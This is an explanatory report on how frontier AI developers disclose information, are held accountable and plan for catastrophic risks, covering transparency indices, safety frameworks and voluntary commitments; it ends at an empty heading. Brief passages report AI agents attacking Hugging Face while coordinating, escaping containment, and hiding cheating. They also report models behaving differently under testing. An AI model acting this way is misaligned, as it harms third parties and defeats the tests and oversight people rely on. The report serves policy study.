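# Transparency and Accountability of AI Developers and Their Plans for Catastrophic Outcomes

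## What AI developers publish and who can hold them to it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know far more about their models than outsiders do because they choose the training data, run the first safety tests, and often use systems internally that are more capable than any available to the public. Much of what governments, researchers and customers know about the dangers of these models therefore comes from documents that the developers write about themselves.

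The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, calls this gap an information asymmetry. It accepts that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. Secrecy can also hide practices a company would rather not defend, such as the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data. Incentives can also discourage caution, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

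### Disclosure, accountability and preparedness

Asking whether a developer is "responsible" combines three questions that need different evidence. Disclosure means what the company tells outsiders. Accountability means whether anyone can make the company answer for its conduct, for instance by stopping a release or imposing a fine. Preparedness means whether the company's plan would work if a catastrophe threatened.

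Disclosure is fairly easy to check, because anyone can read what a company has published and list what it left out. Evidence about accountability comes mostly from what happened when a company broke a promise, or wanted to. Preparedness is the hardest to judge, since no catastrophe has yet tested one of these plans. A company can publish a bad plan in full, or keep all its promises by promising very little, so doing well in one of these areas doesn't mean it does well in the others.

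For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies from A to F. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, a B for governance and accountability, and a D+ for existential safety, meaning preparedness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company did better in any of the three, so even the most open developer in the group came close to failing on preparedness. However, the grades are averaged expert opinions, and the governance grade is based largely on a company's own structures and policies, so it is only a rough measure of accountability to outsiders.

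*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 for openness about its models and how it builds them. But IBM had also signed an international promise to publish a plan for severe AI risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and tracks companies' safety policies, reports in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. IBM's models are much less capable than the most advanced ones, so the missing plan is less worrying than it would be at OpenAI. Still, someone who saw only IBM's score would not know that the plan was missing.

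### The documents

A developer publishes a system card, also called a model card, with a particular model. The card normally covers pre-release test results, the basics of how the developer trained the model, and the model's known limitations. It usually gives few details about the training data. The test results have also become harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Companies write system cards for models they release, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

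A safety framework is a company-wide policy that explains how an AI developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the company sets a threshold of capability or risk and states in advance what it will do when a model reaches it. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, then the company will tighten its security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use in real time. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place.

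A safety framework binds the company, while a behaviour specification describes how the model should behave in various situations, including what it should refuse to do. Developers use specifications to guide training and evaluation, and several publish theirs at least in part. Readers need test results to find out whether the model behaves as specified.

"Risk report" is a looser term for, roughly, a document in which a developer sets out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why it considers its safeguards adequate. Two of the practices that Bengio and colleagues describe are similar. In a transparency report, a company describes how it manages risk in general. At least 20 developers have published one under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries set up. A safety case is more demanding because the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe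 to operate in a particular setting. Outsiders can then look for weak steps in the argument.

A useful incident report explains what went wrong, what harm followed and what the developer changed afterwards. Some reports cover misuse by customers. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, for example, described a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Others cover failures of the developer's own systems, and the first account of these may be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a statement about the incident, but *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described further details that emerged only afterwards, including that the agents had been communicating and collaborating (Hiscott, Blair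 and Hendrycks, 2026).

No single document can serve everyone who needs this information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make this point in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, drawing on long experience of corporate sustainability reporting. A benchmark score may help an AI researcher, but it means little to an investor or a legislator, who would get more from knowing which executive or board member is ultimately responsible for risk. They want AI companies to report regularly and in standard formats, so that readers can compare companies and track changes from year to year. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations, so they are not neutral about the solution. But they seem right about the problem, since a company can publish hundreds of pages and still leave out the fact that a particular reader needs to make a decision.

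### The catastrophes at issue

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. California law draws the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Six kinds of failure come up repeatedly:

- Weapons misuse is the case where a model helps someone to make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that they could not have managed alone.
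- A large cyberattack becomes easier if a model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, for example in the systems that run a power grid.
- Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.
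- AI that speeds up its own development could produce dangerous capabilities faster than people can test for them or build defences.
- Seizure of power by a few people becomes more feasible if capable AI can replace the many soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a takeover would otherwise need.

AI developers' safety frameworks do not give all catastrophic risks equal attention. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) identifies weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common concerns. Most developers treat the theft of model weights as a matter of information security. METR examined twelve frameworks and does not list seizure of power by a few people among the threats in any of them.

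Views on loss of control have shifted within a year. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described incidents from that summer in which AI agents escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. None of these incidents was a catastrophe by the California definition. Bengio criticized the companies' lack of preparedness, saying they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions."

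### How the promises arose

Most of the commitments that outsiders now try to enforce began as voluntary ones. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, contains the text. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The commitments included no thresholds or penalties, and no company promised to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

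In 2023, METR proposed policies built on capability thresholds, and the first company put one into practice that September. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not given the British government's testing institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

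The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

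This went much further than the White House text, but the companies kept most of the decisions. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges whether a model has crossed them. It also decides when to withhold information from the public, which it may do if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the heading of accountability, the signatories promised only internal arrangements: assigned roles, sufficient resources and continuous review. They could also change their approach as long as they published the reasons.

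By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit, as METR noted in 2024, so the summit can have prompted at most nine, though people often credit it with all twelve. Eight other signatories had not delivered what they promised. Six had published nothing, IBM had only its summary, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. One of the six, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

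By then some of the companies that had published were backing away from their commitments. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) inferred that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. The latest large agreement is also voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

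### Who could enforce them

A company's board can overrule its managers if it has the information and authority to do so, but at Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Employees often see problems first but may risk their jobs by speaking up, so some laws now protect whistleblowers. Outside testers can contradict a company's claims about a model, though they usually depend on that company for access. Regulators in the European Union and California have begun to turn companies' safety frameworks into legal obligations, but the wording is often too vague to establish whether a company has kept its commitments, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Governments can also intervene more directly. In 2026, the US government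 asked OpenAI to limit the preview of a new model to "trusted partners" and had Anthropic restrict access to two others, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #77*. Courts can award damages after the fact, but a victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, especially when the evidence sits inside the company and several firms share responsibility for the product. Journalists can't compel a company to act, but they can publish what it left out, which sometimes gives a regulator or a court information it can use.

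## How much developers disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that can serve many purposes. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored the companies that build these models on how much they disclose about them. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies repeated over several years. It measures only disclosure, not accountability or preparedness.

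### How a company earns a point

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 are "upstream" and cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power, labour and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The other 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company handles problems after release. A company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for publishing the results of its risk tests. By a rough count, only a fifth to a quarter of the indicators deal with risks, safeguards, incidents or oversight, so the total score is weak evidence of how openly a company discusses catastrophic risk.

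Companies supply much of the information themselves. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. According to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025), the researchers used public documents to compile reports on six more: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. Wan and colleagues report that one company said it wasn't an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

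Two researchers score each indicator separately and then discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. A company that puts effort into the process will therefore score higher than an equally open one that doesn't respond to the researchers.

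Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how the scoring works. It covers o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025. One indicator requires a developer to name its crawler (software that visits web pages and copies them) and explain how website owners can opt out. OpenAI earned the point by answering that its crawler is GPTBot and that owners can block it through robots.txt (a file of instructions for crawlers) or by blocking the internet addresses OpenAI publishes for it.

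Another indicator covers the methods a developer used to acquire its training data, such as crawling, licensing data, reusing data from its own products, paying people to write new material, or generating text with other models. OpenAI quoted a sentence from its system card, which mentions public information from the internet, "information that we partner with third parties to access", and information from users, trainers and researchers. The index's researchers gave OpenAI no point because they found the exact methods unclear. A reader can guess at some of them, but can't tell whether "partner" means a paid licence or whether other models generated any of the data.

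Developers can also earn points while disclosing little. OpenAI earned the point for crawling, but what it disclosed doesn't show which sites GPTBot copied. A developer can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by stating that it doesn't know what they are.

### Three editions

The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies, which averaged 37 points with a high of 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same 100 indicators to 14 companies, and the average rose to 58. Much of that rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they had companies write reports, which included information the companies had never published before.

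In December 2025 the average score fell to 40.69. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives it as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

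About two thirds of the 17-point fall in the average comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index had averaged more than 60 the year before.

Even the five or six points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made some of the old ones stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Mistral also distorts the comparison. It stopped submitting its own report, and its flagship is now a closed model, while anyone could download the weights of the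 previous one. The other eight companies fell by only one or two points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses elsewhere.

Some companies did become more secretive, however. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Overall, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI disclosed much less than before, while IBM and Writer disclosed much more, so the headline "transparency is declining" is broader than the index supports.

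IBM's score also calls for some caution. The researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's answers copy the examples' format. Copying the format is reasonable, and IBM did release information that no other company has. But the copying suggests that part of the gap between IBM and its rivals reflects how hard each company tried. Stanford's center and institute also have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results.

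No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. The latest scores are therefore for models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have more capable successors.

### What companies keep quiet about

Companies disclose the least about what goes into their models and what happens after release. The table uses figures from Wan and colleagues to show the average share of points that the 13 companies earned on selected subjects in 2025.

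| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size and composition of training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and hardware for training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its benefits | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks and risk testing | 32% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

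Eight of the 13 companies received no points on disclosure of the size and composition of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported on many licensing deals at other companies. Only IBM and Writer disclosed their training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model) and what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's.

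The gaps in risk testing matter more for catastrophic outcomes. Twelve of the companies published tests of what their models could do, which also serve as advertising. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

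Companies that let anyone download their models' weights aren't necessarily open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so, and they scored between 26 and 32 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of this kind and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

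At the end of 2026, developers have still not disclosed the training compute of any leading model, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for many models, but these can be wrong by a factor of 30, and it has none for almost all the leading models of the past year. The figure matters because AI can improve through more compute or better methods. If most of the progress comes from more compute, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power lines will limit its speed. If most of it comes from better methods, progress could be much faster, and governments would have less time to prepare. Only the companies and a few regulators have the data to tell which is happening.

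Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organisations had published about their models after release. It found more public information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are, which is what someone worried about catastrophes would most want to know.

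### Why companies that sell to businesses disclose more

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Together with Amazon, which the researchers put in the same group, they averaged 68 points. Companies that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 22.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure than consumers do. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it may want to know whether the training data was pirated or how the developer tested for harmful outputs. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use has little use for a breakdown of its training data.

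This is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and Amazon scored only 39. Alternatively, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may have less to hide because none of them competes to build the most capable model. The developers that probably used the most computing power to train their models disclose the least about it. The index can't separate these explanations, because almost no company in it both trains frontier models and sells only to businesses.

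### Why silence doesn't reveal bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect more disclosure than this. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers with good news will publish it, and that buyers will then assume the worst about sellers who stay silent. By this argument, nearly all sellers end up disclosing, even if no law requires it.

Suppose five developers sell models that look alike but differ in safety, and buyers who knew how safe each model was would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 for them. If all five developers stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $60. The two best developers can get more by proving how safe their models are, so they publish. Buyers then know that any silent developer is one of the bottom three, and they will pay only $40. The $60 developer now does better by publishing, which lowers the price of a silent developer's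 model to $30, so the $40 developer publishes too. The worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, but buyers can infer from its silence that its model is the least safe. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. If it costs each developer $25, perhaps because it attracts lawsuits, the best developer still publishes and keeps $75. The other four are worth $50 on average, so the $80 developer also publishes and keeps $55. The remaining three can each get $40 by staying silent. The $60 developer would keep only $35 if it published, so it and the two below it stay silent. If disclosure costs $45, nobody publishes.

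Disclosing training data can expose a developer to very large copyright claims. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, while a company that breaks California's law on training-data disclosure risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer may rationally choose to break a disclosure law rather than publish evidence that copyright owners could use against it.

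The example also assumes that developers can hide the truth but can't lie about it. If the worst developer can publish the same reassuring document as the best, buyers learn nothing from either. Someone who can only use the finished model cannot check many claims about its training data, such as how many documents it included, whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the data workers earned. The model's output is also unreliable evidence of what it trained on, because a model may fail to reproduce a book that it did train on and can sometimes produce a passage word for word that its training data never contained.

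Buyers also have to penalize developers that disclose nothing, and they mostly don't. If they kept paying $60 for such a developer's model whatever the others did, only the two best developers would have a reason to publish. Many buyers wouldn't understand a technical disclosure, and those who did might have no alternative. As Shen and colleagues observe, developers tend to train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects may find that every good model was trained this way.

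The theory is even weaker for catastrophic risk. Most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model, so buyers have little reason to pay extra to prevent it, and even in a perfect market developers would mainly disclose what matters to customers.

The largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but gain little from a high one. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

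Their account fits fairly well with the version of the theory in which disclosure can harm a company. Anthropic and OpenAI earned every point for safeguards in products built on their models, where disclosure does them little harm and customers find it useful. They earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, where disclosure could help competitors or people suing them. Neither account explains well why companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 upstream points and Mistral none. The authors conclude that a lot depends on how much a company's leaders care about transparency, which seems right, though IBM's customers and smaller models probably made it easier for its leaders to care.

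A company's silence is therefore hard to interpret. A company that won't describe its training data may have used pirated books, but it may also be protecting a clever method or following cautious legal advice.

### The case for secrecy

Google gives the most detailed defence of not disclosing. It says that publishing its data sources would make it easier for attackers to corrupt a model by planting material that its developer is likely to collect, which is known as data poisoning. It argues that a precise compute figure could help competitors work out its methods, especially when combined with details of the model's design and data. It also says there is no standard way to report environmental effects. For 27 of the indicators, Anthropic says only that the information is proprietary.

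The trade-secret argument has some force, but it applies much better to a full description of the training process than to a single number such as total compute. Developers spend heavily on finding better training methods, and a rival could save a lot of money by learning which ones worked. Google's objection is mostly about what someone could infer from several facts together, so it doesn't show that total compute would be dangerous to publish alone. Ritchie notes that companies already have to know this number for their reports to regulators and could publish it within a day. It is also hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning how much a developer's data workers earn.

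Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the exact defences around a model's weights, but a general description is less risky. Anthropic and Google earned the point for explaining how they prevent the theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues think a company can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

The legal argument for withholding information is the least attractive one, though it may be the most important in practice. The risk of a copyright lawsuit explains why a company stays silent, but it gives the public no reason to accept that silence.

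### Three disclosure fallacies

Lawmakers can require disclosure when companies don't disclose enough voluntarily, but Shen and colleagues warn that this may achieve less than lawmakers expect. They aren't hostile to transparency, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, helped write the index. Their main example is AB 2013, a California law that had just taken effect when they wrote. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

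The first fallacy is a mismatch between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to publish. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist who wants to know whether a particular novel is included would need a way to search the data, which no current law provides. Part of the problem comes from changes made to the bill. After companies objected that it threatened trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later let companies give general ranges instead of numbers.

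The second is the belief that companies will tell the truth because a law says they must. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but the labels have a poor record. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling. AI disclosures are harder to check than vitamin content, and government agencies have few people with the expertise to check them.

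The third is the assumption that companies will behave better once the information is public. When US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, because a company was less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement under AB 2013 looks similar. It applies to all of Google's generative AI services and says that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Such a broad statement protects Google against a charge of concealment, but nobody can act on it.

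In its statement, OpenAI says that it uses public data, data accessed through partnerships with third parties, and information from users, trainers and researchers. This is almost the same sentence that earned o3 no point in the index, except that OpenAI now also mentions synthetic data, meaning data generated by models. Anthropic's statement is more detailed than either, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI instead sued, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets and forces companies to speak.

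The paper's evidence is limited. It relies heavily on comparisons with food and home loans, and it looked at AB 2013 too early to measure any effect on how companies train their models. Its criticisms also apply more to summaries of training data than to disclosures such as incident reports, which can be useful even if only a few experts read them. The paper recommends that each law have one clear purpose, a standard format and an agency with the money to enforce it. It also recommends disclosures that journalists, academics and nonprofits can analyse for everyone else, because most people will never read a training-data summary.

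## What the published safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is harder to judge than a summary of training data, because much of the framework concerns models the company hasn't built yet. A reader should be able to tell from it what the company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, and later check whether the company did it. Most of the published frameworks are too vague for that, though the vague parts differ from one framework to another.

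### From a risk to a stopping rule

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has adapted well-established methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for AI developers. The developer first works out what could go wrong and how, such as the steps someone might take to make a pathogen with a model's help. It then sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Ideally this combines a probability with a size of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

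Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the developer needs a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory skills. It sets the level of safeguards required at a particular score, and it has to measure the safeguards too. For example, it might require that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) succeed. If the developer can't reach the required level, it stops until it can.

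The steps depend on each other. Suppose people try 10,000 times a year to get a model's help with a weapon. If 1% of the attempts succeed, that is 100 successes a year, and at 0.01% it is one. Whether 100 is too many depends on how much the model helps each time and how much risk the developer has decided to accept. A developer that hasn't decided how much risk to accept can't tell whether its 1% limit is strict or lax.

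### Biology under OpenAI's framework

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and was still in force when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons meet these criteria. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

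OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. In biology, this is roughly the difference between helping a novice make a known pathogen and helping an expert design a new one.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for further testing, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

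If the model reaches High, OpenAI needs security controls against theft and safeguards against misuse. The misuse safeguards should make the model resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and limit riskier kinds of access to vetted users. Staff then write a second report listing each route to severe harm, the safeguards along it, how well they worked in tests, and how much risk remains. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it promises to "halt further development" if they are inadequate.

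This plan connects dangers to responses fairly completely, and most companies have nothing as good. But OpenAI doesn't publish the test score at which a model counts as High in biology. It lists "potential safeguards" without promising to use any particular one, and it sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. It also defines severe harm without saying how likely that harm must be for OpenAI to consider the risk unacceptable. An outsider could check that OpenAI wrote the two reports, but not whether their contents justified the word "sufficiently".

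xAI has almost the opposite problem. It describes five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where its models should not give substantial help, and it sets a numerical threshold using questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. However, the Future of Life Institute found that crossing the threshold doesn't trigger any specific safeguard. xAI also leaves itself room to release a model that does badly on a benchmark, on the grounds that "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks". A number without a consequence attached is not much of a commitment.

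### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents is SaferAI's study by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025 and later revised. They scored all twelve companies with a published framework, including the best-known developers as well as G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver from South Korea, Cohere from Canada and the coding start-up Magic.

The study scores each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0 means that the framework never mentions the subject and 50% means decent information with important gaps. A firm promise to do something scores higher than a statement that the company might do it. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The researchers weighted the criteria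 by importance within each area and counted the four areas equally.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards and monitoring | Identifying risks | Setting limits and measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
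| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Anthropic's one-point lead comes entirely from governance, and OpenAI would lead by about three points on the average of the other three areas. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place also needs a caveat. Cohere's last place partly reflects its framework's different purpose. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere, for example, explicitly leaves out self-replicating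 AI because it considers the research on it immature.

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best answer any company gave on each criterion. Suppose there are only two companies and two criteria that count equally. Company A scores 90% for board oversight and 10% for security, and company B scores 30% and 70%. Both average 50%. A company with A's board oversight and B's security would average 80%, so the peer ceiling is 80%.

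Taking the highest score among the twelve real companies on each criterion gives a ceiling of 54%, three times the median. The study argues that companies could promise much more than they do, since somebody in the industry has already promised each part of it. This is mostly convincing, but on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise a lot while giving up little. Using the highest of twelve scores also tends to pick up the scorers' more generous judgements, so the true ceiling may be a bit lower.

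The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 points in governance but only 22 in setting limits and measures. In governance, AI companies could now copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Nobody has a well-tested way to calculate how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, and even the best frameworks offer little to copy on limits and measures. Scores for safeguards are similarly split. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against theft, which it described in nearly three pages, down to specific encryption standards, while no company scored above 40% for its measures against misuse.

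### Missing numbers and unlisted risks

No company states its tolerance as a probability combined with a size of harm, though several give one of the two. xAI, like OpenAI, puts a number on the harm: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta describes particular outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. Google DeepMind refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Without a stated probability, a company that says "we will not accept thousands of deaths" could tolerate a one-in-ten chance of them each year or a one-in-a-million chance.

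Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for defining numerical signs of danger, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. One of the few numbers is in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, which includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company sets a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, and none shows that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its own tolerance.

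Ten of the twelve frameworks also include little or nothing about changes in the outside world. Even if a model stays the same, a threshold that was safe when attackers had few skills and little money can become unsafe if attackers improve or if it gets cheaper to draw dangerous help out of the model.

Companies do even less to look for risks that aren't on their lists. SaferAI scored nine companies at zero for this and none above 10%. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and called the existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the version that SaferAI scored has no equivalent. In 2026, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that companies define dangerous capabilities narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". A company can't write a threshold for a risk it hasn't identified, but it could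 say who is responsible for looking for new risks, how often they look, and what happens when they find one.

### "Will" and "may"

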